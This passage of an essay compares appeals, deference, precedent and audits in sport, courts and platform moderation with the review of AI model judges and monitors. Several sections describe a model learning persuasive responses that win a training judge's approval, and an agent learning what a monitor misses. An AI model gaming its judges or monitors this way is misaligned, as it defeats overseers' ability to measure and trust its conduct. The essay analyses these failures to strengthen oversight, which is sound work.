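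The panel's votes also show how vague "clear and obvious" is. On eight of the 20 missed interventions, the panel split 3–2 over whether the video assistant should have stepped in. In three of those eight, including a late challenge on Manchester City's Phil Foden at Newcastle, two members thought the referee had been right. Calling a mistake obvious is odd when two of five trained observers don't think it was one. A stricter definition might require four votes out of five, which would cut the 20 missed interventions to 12.

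Other cases leave no such doubt. In September 2026, the panel voted 5–0 that Maatsen's reckless challenge on Guimaraes should have been a penalty, and 5–0 that the video assistant should have intervened. Even so, video review was improving the results. The Premier League reported that, over the first two rounds of that season, the panel judged 84% of decisions correct as made on the field and 96% correct after review. Those figures include offside decisions, where replay helps much more than it does with subjective calls.

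A further weakness is that the video assistant only advises, and the referee decides whether to change their own ruling after watching the replay on a pitchside monitor. When Arsenal played Hull City in November 2026, the referee reviewed a foul on Kai Havertz and still gave no penalty, because Havertz was offside. Critchlow (2026) reports in *KMI Panel confirms Arsenal should have had penalty vs Hull City* that the panel voted 5–0 for a penalty, since the defender had held Havertz before any offside offense. Because the replay showed the order of events, the referee's feel for the match was not a reason to defer to the first ruling.

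Referees rejected the video assistant's advice only four times in 2025–26, and the panel thought two of those rejections were wrong. Four cases are too few to establish much, but an institution that wants a real appeal should give the final decision to someone who didn't make the first one.

### Cricket's margin of error and the field of play

Cricket defines its threshold more precisely. A batter can be out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits their leg and would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three wooden posts behind them. Nobody can observe what the ball would have done, so on review a tracking system projects its path. If at least half of the ball would have hit the stumps, that part of the decision goes against the batter. If the ball would have missed, the batter is not out. If less than half of it would have hit, the result is "umpire's call", and the original decision stands,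 whether it was out or not out.

Umpire's call allows for the projection's margin of error, since a ball that barely clips the stumps on the screen might have missed them in reality. Critics dislike the rule because two identical deliveries can have opposite results, but any deference makes some results depend on who ruled first. Cricket's version has the advantage that players know beforehand how wrong a decision must be to be overturned. A team also keeps its review after an umpire's call, so it loses nothing for raising a reasonable doubt.

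An evaluator could set a similar band for a model judge. If repeated runs on the same transcript give severity scores that vary by up to 8 points out of 100, and the limit for acceptable conduct is 50, then a second score of 70 is a reason to reverse a first ruling of "acceptable", but a score of 54 is not.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) defers even more. Under its field-of-play doctrine, it won't review judgments that officials make during competition unless they acted in bad faith or arbitrarily, for example because of a bribe. At the 2004 Olympics, judges undervalued the difficulty of a parallel bars routine by the South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young by 0.1 points, and Yang finished third, 0.049 points behind the winner. The sport's international federation admitted the mistake, but CAS let the result stand. The gymnasts had one more event to perform after the error, and nobody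 could know how they would have done with the correct scores in front of them. (Jordan Chiles's case escaped the doctrine because it concerned the timing of an inquiry, not the quality of a routine.)

Such strong deference suits a contest that has to end on the day, but it is much less suitable for rulings about AI models. A monitor's misreading of "reckless" affects the next session as well as the last one, and a reviewer can still check the log.

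### When a second level is worth its cost

An institution that wants more accurate decisions can spend money on improving the first ruling or on hearing appeals. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). He argued that appeals can be the better investment because the losing party often knows whether the first judge made a mistake. If only people with good grounds appeal, the institution spends its money reviewing rulings that are wrong.

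Suppose an institution makes 1,000 rulings, 150 of them wrong, and has $100,000 to spend on reducing errors. Spending $100 more on each first ruling might halve the errors, preventing 75. Alternatively, the institution could hear 200 appeals at $500 each. The benefit depends on which 200 cases it hears. The first row of the table assumes that everyone with a wrong ruling appeals, along with 50 people whose rulings were right. The reviewers decide every case afresh.

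| How the 200 cases reach the reviewer | Reviewer right 95% of the time | Reviewer right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Losing parties who usually recognize a mistake | 140 fewer errors | 100 fewer errors |
| Random selection | 20 fewer errors | 20 more errors |

Even the weaker reviewer does more good than spending the same money on first rulings, provided the appeals are well chosen. If they are chosen at random, this reviewer does harm, because 170 of the 200 first rulings were right and the reviewer wrongly overturns a quarter of those.

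An appeal is worth its cost when

net errors removed per appeal × cost of an error > cost of the appeal

The better reviewer removes 140 errors in 200 well-chosen appeals, or 0.7 per appeal, so a $500 appeal pays for itself if an error costs more than about $714. If appeals are selected at random, the reviewer removes 0.1 errors per appeal, and an error must cost more than $5,000 to justify the expense.

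How much a reviewer should defer also depends on which cases people appeal. The earlier 65% figure assumed that the first judge was right in 85% of the cases under review. In the well-chosen appeals, the first judge was right in only 50 of 200 cases (25%). If the reviewer who is right 75% of the time disagrees with one of those rulings, the chance that the ruling was correct is about 10%. The relevant accuracy is therefore the first judge's record in appealed cases, which may be far worse than the overall record.

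Shavell's argument requires the cost of appealing to discourage people who have no real grounds. Suppose a reversal is worth $2,000 to the loser, and the reviewer reverses 95% of wrong rulings and 5% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $1,900 on average to someone with a wrong ruling and $100 to anyone else, so any fee between those amounts deters only people whose rulings were right. But if the reviewer defers so much that it reverses only 20% of wrong rulings, an appeal against a wrong ruling is worth just $400, and a $500 fee deters everybody. An institution that starts deferring more should consider lowering its fees.

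The separation fails when stakes vary widely, as on Polymarket, or when people don't know they have lost, as is common with AI agents. Reviewers then need another way to find promising cases, such as looking for sessions where two monitors disagreed. Without one, the developer may do more good by spending the money on a better first judge.

### Reviewing rulings about an AI agent

Suppose an agent finds a password in a shared company file and uses it to open a payroll database. A model judge rules that this was acceptable, and the payroll team appeals. The reviewer should treat the parts of that ruling differently.

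1. Does "unauthorized access" include using a password that any employee could read? This is a question about what the behavior specification means, and the answer will govern thousands of other sessions. The reviewer should decide it afresh.
2. Had the agent read the notice restricting the database before it logged in? This is a question of fact. If the model judge has read the whole log and cites the relevant entries, the reviewer should accept its finding unless the log contradicts it.
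3. Was the agent reckless? The reviewer can borrow the test from *Lakeridge*. If the answer depends on the details of this session, some deference makes sense. If the reviewer has to explain what recklessness means for agents that come across passwords, later judges will need that explanation, and it calls for fresh review.
4. Should the operator suspend the agent for one week or two? Either may be reasonable, so the reviewer should step in only if the first arbiter ignored something important or chose a length far out of proportion to the conduct.

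The human reviewer in such a case may be slower than the model judge and know less about software. That is a good reason to defer on technical facts, but not on the meaning of the specification, because people wrote it and have to answer for it. For example, a person who knew the purpose of OpenAI's passage on imminent harm could have corrected the model judges' ruling on CPR without any technical skill.

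The legal argument for deferring on facts also rests on a trial judge's experience. For a model judge, the equivalent is accuracy on test cases with known answers, and a reviewer should defer to it only on the types of question where it has shown that accuracy. A model that reliably reports which files an agent opened may still be poor at inferring why.

Reviewers should be especially careful about deferring to findings about motives. Anthropic first found that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, but staff changed their minds after rerunning the model. A reviewer who looked only for clear error in the transcript might well have let the first finding stand. Unlike an appeals court, a reviewer of AI conduct can often replay the events of a case, and should do so before deferring on a question that a rerun could help answer.

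Reviewers also need to be careful about overturning a monitor's decision to clear a session when violations are rare. Suppose 5% of sessions contain a violation, and the monitor is right 85% of the time and the reviewer 95%, whether or not there is a violation. If the reviewer checks random sessions and sees a violation in one that the monitor cleared, the monitor is still right about 85% of the time, because clean sessions are so common that the reviewer's false alarms outnumber the real violations found. The reviewer's disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence. A reviewer has much stronger grounds if they can point to specific evidence, such as a log entry showing that the agent copied payroll data. And if the possible harm is serious, even a 15% chance that the monitor missed something justifies a closer look.

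Finally, a formal rule of deference can add to automation bias, because reviewers who already tend to trust the machine are also told to overturn only clear errors. One remedy is to split the decision in two, as the football panel does with its votes. The reviewer first records whether the ruling was right, ideally before seeing the model's reasons, and only then whether any mistake was serious enough to reverse. The developer could then review the rulings that reviewers thought were wrong but left in place, to see whether the threshold for reversal was too high.

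## Enforcing rulings, keeping precedents and revising the rules

A ruling that survives an appeal still has to take effect. On Polymarket this happens automatically, because the software that holds the traders' money also pays the winners. Most other arbiters depend on the losing party to comply, and some can't require it to. Coimisiún na Meán's *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026), a notice from the Irish media regulator, confirms that the decisions of the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies do not bind platforms.

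### How often platforms comply

User Rights, the dispute body in Berlin, asks platforms what they did after each case. Eder and colleagues report that in 2025 the platforms ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

These figures include cases in which the platform had no adverse ruling to obey, either because it backed down before User Rights ruled or because User Rights agreed with it. Suppose a platform backs down early in 20 cases out of 100, wins 30 and loses 50, and then obeys 10 of the 50 rulings against it. Its rate would be 60%, although it obeyed only one in five adverse rulings. Meta's rate of 13% is low even though it includes cases with no adverse ruling.

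Users care more about whether they got what they asked for, which happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% on Meta's platforms. All three companies face the same law, so it alone can't explain the gap. Default decisions may explain part of it, since they give a platform no reasons to act on.

The Digital Services Act does apply some pressure by requiring platforms to publish the share of these decisions they implement. Eder and colleagues point out that regulators can compare those figures with the dispute bodies' own. But both sides have to keep count, and at least one dispute body has trouble finding out what platforms do after it rules. An arbiter that can't enforce its rulings should publish how often each company complies, with a separate count for rulings that went against the company.

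### Binding rulings and optional advice

Meta has promised its Oversight Board more than the law requires it to give the dispute bodies. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out every case decision. It does not have to follow the Board's policy recommendations. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* commits the company only to answering each one publicly within 60 days. In May 2026, for example, Meta declined a recommendation to write a separate policy for AI-generated content.

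The share of the Oversight Board's recommendations that Meta has adopted depends on what counts as adoption. In December 2025, the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reported that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's earlier *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gave 74% for "implementation or progress". Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80% of 326, but that includes recommendations whose feasibility Meta has only agreed to explore.

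The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* has one category for recommendations that Meta explored and then rejected, and another for changes that Meta reports without publishing proof. An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and two closed. The share Meta has finished is therefore probably well below 75%.

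The Board could measure the effects of some of the finished changes. It had argued that an Iranian protest slogan, literally "death to Khamenei", was political rhetoric rather than a threat. After Meta agreed to allow the slogan during the protests, Instagram posts containing it rose 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) credits the Board's advice for more specific notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a government report.

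The Board has less influence on larger decisions. A company can obey every ruling on individual posts while changing the system that moderates them. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that Meta ended its US fact-checking program in January 2025 and that the Board called the decision hasty three months later. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told reporters that moderation on Meta's platforms had become worse since the Board began work. That doesn't show that the Board failed, because moderation might have deteriorated further without it.

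### A ruling on an account ban

The Oversight Board ruled only on content until *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on whether Meta had been right to permanently disable an account. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third attacked her with a sexual insult.

Meta acted on the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there, and they forwarded her complaints twice. After the first time, reviewers removed the insult. After the second, reviewers found the bullseye posts and disabled the account.

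The Board upheld the ban on June 4, but found serious faults in the process:

- Meta left clear threats online for a long time, and a target without contacts at the company would have had no recourse.
- Its published rules contradicted each other. One page put a 30-day restriction at five strikes, another at ten.
- Reviewers deciding whether to ban an account for a single grave violation had to weigh factors as broad as "user behavior and recent activity", so different reviewers could reach different results on the same evidence.
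- Nothing lay between mild penalties and a permanent ban. Meta had restricted this account ten times, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live, and the threats were in ordinary posts.

The Board also received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said they had lost accounts without understanding why. Some reported that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. The Board responded that running a case through the same automated process a second time is not an effective appeal, and this applies equally to model judges.

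This case was a pilot, so the Board offered principles for the whole industry but made no formal recommendations. Meta's promise to reply within 60 days therefore didn't apply to the faults. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. On December 2 it announced another case, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

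### Following, distinguishing and overruling

The account ruling will probably shape how the Board decides that next case. A precedent is a past ruling that later arbiters must either follow or explain departing from. It matters most when a later arbiter would have preferred a different answer, because it doesn't constrain one who already agrees with it.

An arbiter follows a precedent when the important facts are the same. In the bullseye case, the Board found that removing a visual threat was justified, following its earlier ruling on a visual threat against a human rights defender in Peru.

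An arbiter distinguishes a precedent by showing that an important fact is different in the new case. The Board had protected violent language in the Iranian slogan and in comments about Japan's prime minister because those threats were figurative. It found no sign that the bullseyes were figurative, so the earlier rulings didn't cover this case, though they remained good precedents.

Overruling means declaring that an earlier ruling was wrong and should no longer guide anyone. The US Supreme Court did this in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), when it ended the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognized in 1973. The majority said that following precedent was a norm but "not an inexorable command", while the dissenting justices accused the majority of abandoning that norm.

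The main benefit of precedent is that people in the same position get the same answer. It doesn't make the answers more accurate by itself. Suppose 100 unclear questions each arise 1,000 times, and any judge has a 90% chance of answering correctly. If every judge starts afresh and their errors are independent, each question gets about 100 wrong rulings, or about 10,000 in total. If the first ruling on each question binds every later judge, about ten questions get the wrong answer all 1,000 times, which also makes about 10,000 wrong rulings.

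But a binding ruling justifies more care, because many later rulings depend on it. If the institution takes enough care with those first 100 rulings to make them 97% accurate, only about 3,000 of the 100,000 rulings will be wrong. A repeated mistake is also easier to notice than scattered ones, and a single overruling corrects all later cases.

The drawback of keeping precedents is that an early mistake persists until somebody overrules it. When a reviewer at Meta decides that an image breaks the rules, the company can add it to a matching bank, and software then removes every copy. In a case that Meta's Oversight Board decided in 2022, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank. The Board warns that such a mistake can affect thousands or even millions of posts.

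A matching bank is an extreme form of precedent because the software applies an earlier ruling to every matching image and can't distinguish or overrule it. It treats a newspaper that posts an image to condemn it the same as someone who posts it to praise it. On the Board's advice, Meta built a system that detects a sudden rise in wrongful removals, so that staff can take the image out of the bank. Any collection of AI rulings would need a similar safeguard, such as a review of every precedent whose later applications are often overturned on appeal.

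Lawyers in many European countries give less weight to a single decision. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) mentions their doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, under which precedent becomes authoritative only after a long series of similar rulings. This protects against one bad early decision but leaves the law uncertain for longer. For model judges, the protection would be weaker than it looks, because five models that agree may all have made the same mistake.

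### Joining decided cases to written principles

Caputo argues that AI alignment and jurisprudence, the theory of how judges should decide, face the same basic problem of how to control powerful actors' future decisions, in situations nobody has foreseen, using language written in advance. Judges consider both the written rule and how others have applied it, and each application makes the rule's meaning more specific. Caputo therefore wants developers to combine principles, as in Constitutional AI, with a body of decided cases.

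He connects this with an old dispute in legal theory. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should read the law in light of the moral principles that best justify it, which resembles training a model on a constitution. Cass Sunstein emphasized reasoning by analogy from one case to the next. People can agree that two cases deserve the same result without agreeing on a theory that explains why, which makes analogy attractive to a developer whose users hold very different values.

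Suppose OpenAI considered the disputed request to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's story in Gen-Z slang and ruled that the exception for users' own material takes priority over the passage on pushing back. It could revise the specification, but it could also record the case and the reasons for the ruling. A judge who later saw a refusal to turn a grandfather's war diary into a sitcom would then have a similar case to follow, even if the specification didn't mention diaries or sitcoms.

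Researchers have begun to build such collections. Caputo cites Feng and colleagues' *Case Repositories* (2023) and Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding*, which uses precedents to guide decisions by people and AI models. He has since started working with these researchers, so he is not an entirely independent supporter of their work.

There is some indirect evidence that showing a model past decisions helps it judge. Jung and colleagues got a better measure of a model's confidence by showing it a few past decisions by each of five people and having it predict how each would rule. But the model was imitating individual tastes and didn't have to explain why one case resembled another. The improvement also came partly from simulating five people.

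A direct test would compare three versions of the same judge on cases that people had already decided. The first would see only the written criteria, the second would also see randomly chosen precedents, and the third would see the criteria and the precedents most relevant to the case. The random precedents are needed because any worked examples might help a model understand the task. The test would show a benefit from relevant rulings only if the third version did better than the second.

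Kolt and colleagues, including Caputo, are more cautious and write that AI systems can't yet make the complex normative judgments that reasoning from precedent requires. That may be too pessimistic about the newest models, but a developer should test an AI judge on the kind of case it will decide before assuming so.

### Who picks the cases, and which ones are alike

Whoever selects the precedents can influence later rulings without changing the criteria. Kolt and colleagues criticize developers for choosing principles opaquely and with little public input. A bank of cases could be more opaque still, since few people would read thousands of rulings to find out which kinds were missing.

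The account ban is a good example. Meta chose which case to refer to the Oversight Board, and threats to a journalist's life made the ban easy to defend. But many commenters said Meta had banned them for posting child exploitation material that they had never posted. Under its current rules, the Board can't hear those complaints as appeals. Its first precedent on account bans therefore came from a case where Meta was right, and the Board added that its decision wasn't a general endorsement of how Meta bans people.

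A developer that supplied all the cases for its own model's judge could produce a similar effect without lying, by submitting only incidents where the model's conduct was easy to excuse. An outside evaluator should choose at least some of the cases, including a random sample of ordinary sessions and some that users contested.

Deciding which cases are alike is also hard. Software usually searches a large collection for similar text, but cases with similar text can differ in ways that matter to the ruling. Suppose the ruling that let an agent open a payroll database with a shared password becomes a precedent. A second agent does the same after reading a notice that only payroll staff may log in. The two transcripts could match almost word for word, but the notice is a good reason to rule differently. A closer precedent for the second case might be one about a building's door code, even though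 it would share almost no vocabulary with either transcript.

Lawyers deal with this by separating a ruling's holding, the rule it establishes, from the facts of the case, though Caputo warns that the line is difficult to draw. For AI cases, each arbiter could list the facts that decided the ruling and say which of them, if different, would have changed it. The next judge would then compare cases by those facts instead of by general subject. The Oversight Board takes a related precaution by stating that its case summaries have no value as precedents, since a summary may omit a fact that a later arbiter needs.

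Evaluators can test whether a judge uses precedents properly by changing one fact at a time. In the payroll case, removing the notice should change the ruling. Renaming the database should not, and if it does, the judge is matching words instead of comparing facts.

### When a model learns from the rulings

Caputo compares precedent with training data, because both carry past decisions into new ones. An important difference is that precedents guide the judge, whereas training changes the model being judged. When developers reward a model for favorable rulings, it can become better behaved or merely better at persuading the judge, since both earn the same reward.

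People also learn to exploit the way referees make decisions. A footballer who knows what earns a penalty can fall more convincingly. But a player gets only a handful of such decisions in a season, while training may expose a model to millions and adjust it slightly each time toward whatever the judge approved.

Suppose 60% of a model's responses are good and the judge approves 90% of them. Another 39% are plainly bad, and the judge approves 10% of those. The last 1% are bad but so persuasive that the judge approves every one. In a simplified form of training, each kind of response becomes more or less common according to its approval rate:

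new share = old share × approval rate / average approval rate

The average approval rate at the start is 58.9%, so after one round the share of good responses rises from 60% to 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.589 = 91.7%. The share of persuasive bad ones rises from 1% to 1.7%, which hardly anyone would notice. The table continues the calculation and adds a second judge that isn't used in training. This judge approves good and plainly bad responses at the same rates as the first, but approves only 20% of the persuasive bad ones.

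| Rounds of training | Good responses | Approved by the training judge | Approved by the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 58.9% | 58.1% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| 20 | 87.9% | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| 40 | 47.0% | 95.3% | 52.9% |

Training works very well at first because it removes the plainly bad responses. After that, persuasive responses have a small advantage over good ones, because the judge approves 100% of the persuasive ones and 90% of the good ones. With repeated training, the persuasive responses become the majority. Someone who saw only the training judge's approval rate would think the model was still improving.

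Real training is less predictable, but Kenton and colleagues observed the same pattern in 2026 when they trained a model on mathematics problems without a critic. They could detect it because the problems had an answer key. A developer training a model to be honest or careful has no such key, so the decline could go unnoticed for longer.

Small biases that hardly matter in a single ruling become important under these conditions. For example, the judge JEV's bias toward elaborate answers would cause a few mistakes in a one-off test, but in training JEV would reward a model for elaboration thousands of times.

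A scoring rubric, which divides a judgment into smaller questions, makes the judge less likely to be swayed by charm. It also gives the model a more precise target to imitate. If the rubric awards a point for mentioning risks before a dangerous action, the model can learn to mention them and take the action anyway. The criteria may also be wrong. Training on the judges' unanimous rulings about CPR would have taught a model to withhold instructions that could save a life.

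### Keeping some judges and cases out of training

The last column of the table shows why developers should keep one judge out of training. Between rounds 3 and 20, the second judge's approval falls by almost seven points while the training judge's rises slightly. The growing gap is a sign that something other than good behavior is earning the reward.

This works only if the second judge has different weaknesses. If it approved 90% of the persuasive bad responses, its overall approval would stay at about 90% after 40 rounds, and the problem would go unnoticed. Judges from leading companies make many of the same mistakes, so using a judge from a different company isn't enough. People should also rule on a sample of the responses, especially those that the training judge approved with the most confidence.

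The developer must also not choose among finished models by the second judge's score. If engineers train 20 versions and release the one that scores highest, they are optimizing against that judge too, though much more slowly. An outside evaluator could control the second judge and report its results only a few times before each release.

Fresh cases guard against a different problem, in which a model learns the answers to particular cases. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in 95% of scenarios from a published bank but only 70% of new ones of similar difficulty. Up to 25 points of its score on the published bank may then come from familiarity. The need for fresh cases conflicts with the use of precedent, because people need to read past rulings to rely on them or criticize them, but anything published can end up in training data. An institution could publish some cases at once with full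 reasons and keep others sealed for testing, replacing the sealed cases with new ones when it eventually released them.

Some rulings should never become rewards or penalties. If a developer penalizes an agent every time a monitor flags a session, the flags may decline because the agent behaves better or because it has learned what the monitor misses, and the developer can no longer tell which from the number of flags. A monitor used to measure misconduct should therefore be kept separate from the judge used in training.

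A developer can keep an incident out of training without wasting the information it provides. After a serious breach, the developer can't reasonably be expected to leave the model unchanged, but it can write new training cases that teach the same principle in other settings and keep the original incident and the monitor's ruling for testing. If an agent copied passwords from a database, for example, the new cases might involve private documents and access badges. Better behavior in the original situation would then be fairly good evidence that the model had learned something general.

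### Changing the text without changing the past

Some rulings show that the criteria themselves are unclear or wrong, which training can't fix. In a 2026 case about a Russian activist who tore up his passport at a press event, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision on one post and also found that Meta should add an exception to its privacy policies. The exception would cover later reports of the same kind.

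AI developers could adopt the Board's routine. An arbiter who finds a gap would propose a change to the behavior specification, and the developer would have 60 days to accept it or explain publicly why not. Before accepting, the developer should apply the new wording to the bank of decided cases. If it would change 30 old rulings when the drafters expected it to change only two, the wording is probably too broad. Once the new version takes effect, the developer should remove precedents that interpreted the replaced passage from the bank, or judges will keep applying the old text by following them.

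Revised rules should apply only to conduct after their publication. Applying them retroactively to people is unfair, because nobody can obey a rule that doesn't exist yet. A model may have no such claim to fairness, but retroactive rules would also distort its record. A developer could loosen its specification after an embarrassing incident and declare that no violation had occurred. Tightening the specification would make the record look worse. If an agent broke the old rules in 2% of sessions last year but would have broken stricter ones in 6%, a chart that mixed the two versions would show a sudden deterioration even though the agent hadn't changed.

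Judging conduct by the rules in force at the time requires a reliable copy of each version. Open Terms Archive's *User Rights* collection records 36 documents from six online services twice a day so that the dispute body can check which rules applied when someone complained. The date of the post matters more for judging conduct, and it may be months earlier. AI developers should archive their specifications in the same way and disclose which version they used to train each model. An agent trained on the March text may break a rule added in June. If the June text was in force, the operator is responsible, but the engineers need to know that the model never learned the rule.

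Some retroactivity is unavoidable when the criteria are unclear. The first arbiter to decide whether "unauthorized access" includes using a shared password must choose a meaning after the agent has already acted. If both readings were reasonable, the arbiter can adopt the stricter one for future cases without penalizing the developer for the past one. Victims of a leak may still deserve compensation, which can depend on the harm to them rather than on whether anyone broke a rule. The operator can also block the agent from using shared passwords that same day, without a finding that the leak was a violation.

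## Checking the arbiters: why overturn rates are not error rates

An institution that keeps its past rulings can use them to find out how often its arbiters are wrong. The easiest figure to publish is the overturn rate, the share of challenged rulings that a reviewer reverses. It can differ greatly from the error rate, the share of all rulings that are wrong, though people often confuse the two.

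Suppose an arbiter makes 10,000 rulings and gets 500 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. Losing parties contest 40% of the wrong rulings, which is 200, and 1% of the right ones, which is 95. A reviewer who never makes a mistake hears these 295 cases and overturns 200, or 68%. Most challenges succeed even though the arbiter was right 95% of the time. The other 300 wrong rulings stand because nobody contested them.

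If e is the error rate, w the share of wrong rulings that people contest, and r the share of right ones, then with a perfect reviewer

overturn rate = (e × w) / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

The overturn rate therefore depends on the losing parties' behavior as well as the arbiter's. The table starts with the example above and then changes the objectors, the arbiter or the reviewer.

| Situation | Wrong rulings | Challenges | Overturned | Overturn rate | Errors left |
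|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 295 | 200 | 68% | 300 |
| People contest 10% of right rulings | 500 | 1,150 | 200 | 17% | 300 |
| The same, with a much worse arbiter | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 50% | 1,200 |
| Original example, but the reviewer reverses only a fifth of the wrong rulings it hears | 500 | 295 | 40 | 14% | 460 |

The arbiter with 2,000 errors has a lower overturn rate than the one in the original example, who made 500. The rate is lowest when the reviewer defers too much. An institution that wanted to look good could tell its reviewers to overturn fewer decisions.

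### Baseball's challenged and unchallenged calls

Most institutions can't compare their overturn rate with their error rate because nobody has worked out the right answer in uncontested cases, but Major League Baseball has cameras that track every pitch. In 2026, under the new challenge system, players challenged 10,557 ball and strike calls and won 5,686 (54%), according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The rate was similar by mid-June, at 53.3% of 4,452 challenges, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

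Umpires are far more accurate than that across all calls. They got a record 92.83% right in 2025, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. Called Third's *The Anatomy of a Missed Call* applied the new automated strike zone to the same season's 379,155 called pitches and found 7.2% of the calls wrong, about 11 per game.

If umpires made as many calls and as many mistakes in 2026 as in 2025, players contested roughly 21% of the wrong calls and 1.4% of the right ones. Their challenges corrected between two and three mistakes per game and left eight or nine uncorrected.

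Players let a mistake stand when they don't notice it, aren't sure, or want to save the challenge for later. In June, the Arizona catcher Gabriel Moreno didn't challenge when the umpire called a ball on a pitch that would have struck out Junior Caminero. Moreno had shifted position late and had a poor view, and his team had asked players to challenge early in a game only when they were certain. Caminero hit the next pitch for a three-run home run. Over the season, Baseball Savant calculates, the average catcher gained only 40% of the runs available from correcting wrong calls, excluding moments when the team had no challenges left.

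The overturn rate also varies with who makes the challenge and how much is at stake. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. By mid-June, players had won 55.1% of challenges with the bases empty but 41.3% with the bases loaded. They had won 58.9% on the first pitch to a batter but 38.3% on a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the at-bat. Called Third estimates that a wrong call on a full count matters about seven times as much as one on the first pitch. Players are probably more willing to make weak challenges when more is at stake, though umpires may also face somewhat different pitches in those situations.

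Sports media have already treated overturn rates as a measure of accuracy. Before the 2026 World Series, FanSided's *How accurate are the World Series umpires?* (2026) ranked the seven home plate umpires by overturn rate. It called Dan Bellino's 59.9% "hard to even fathom" and questioned his selection, though it added that accuracy on all calls matters more. Bellino's figure comes from 142 challenges, out of the thousands of pitches an umpire calls in a season. His rate is about 12 points above the lowest of the seven, Nic Lentz's 48.3%. Chance alone would produce roughly that gap among seven umpires with identical true rates and this many challenges each.

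Even a true error rate can mislead if arbiters get cases of different difficulty. Called Third found that umpires were right 98.6% of the time on pitches more than three inches from the edge of the zone, but only 60.1% of the time within half an inch of it. According to FanGraphs, minor league umpires were slightly more accurate overall than major league umpires in 2025 (93.1% to 92.8%), even though the major league umpires were better on borderline pitches (82.2% to 81.6%) and marginally better on all the others. The minor league umpires had the higher overall accuracy only because pitchers there have worse control and throw fewer borderline pitches.

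Likewise, an AI monitor that reads customer service chats may be a worse judge than one that reads cybersecurity sessions and still have a lower error rate, because its cases are easier. To compare them fairly, an evaluator would give both monitors the same cases, or at least compare their error rates separately on easy and hard cases.

### Reversals on social media

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures for overturned decisions on a much larger scale. Users complained to online platforms about 165 million moderation decisions, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

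This is good evidence that the right to complain is worth having, since tens of millions of complaints led to a different result. It doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong. Calculating an error rate would require the total number of decisions, including those nobody contested. If the total were 1 billion, the reversals would amount to 5% of decisions, and if it were 10 billion, 0.5%. Uncontested mistakes would add to these figures, but we can't tell from complaints how many there were.

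The figures also don't show that the platforms were right in the other 115 million cases, because each platform was reviewing its own decisions and may have repeated its first mistake. Pingen adds that outside bodies overturned the platforms in 52% of the user disputes they resolved. But that figure, like Appeals Centre Europe's 59%, covers only contested decisions. Some of the platforms' own reversals may also be wrong, if the platforms found it easier to give in.

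A platform could estimate its error rate at modest cost by picking a few thousand decisions at random, contested or not, and having people decide them again.

### Random audits

A random audit gives every ruling the same chance of selection, so the result doesn't depend on which rulings the losing parties choose to challenge. The auditor should decide each case without seeing the first ruling. Football's review panel votes on key incidents whether or not anyone complained, but its members already know what the referee decided.

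The precision of an audit depends mainly on the size of the sample. If p is the error rate in a sample of n rulings, then

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 1.96 sets the confidence level, so a range calculated this way contains the true rate about 95% of the time. If an auditor checks 400 rulings and finds 20 wrong, p is 0.05 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021, or about two percentage points. The true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The margin is almost the same whether the 400 came from 10,000 rulings or 10 million. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

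A sample of 400 cases is plenty for an arbiter who is wrong 5% of the time, but far too small for rare violations. Suppose a monitor reads a million sessions of an AI agent and flags 5,000. People check 400 of the 995,000 unflagged sessions and find no violations. The formula above would give a margin of zero, which is wrong because the sample could have missed violations. If 0.75% of the unflagged sessions contained violations, the chance of drawing 400 clean ones would be 0.9925⁴⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore just about compatible with a rate of 0.75%, which would mean about 7,500 missed violations.

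When a sample of n sessions contains no violations, the highest plausible violation rate is about 3 / n. To show that the monitor had missed no more than 100 violations, people would have to read about 30,000 sessions and find no violations. At $25 per review, that would cost about $750,000, compared with $10,000 for the first 400 sessions.

Auditors' own mistakes make a clean sample less reassuring. If auditors notice only half of the violations in the sessions they check, a clean sample of 400 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, or 15,000 missed cases.

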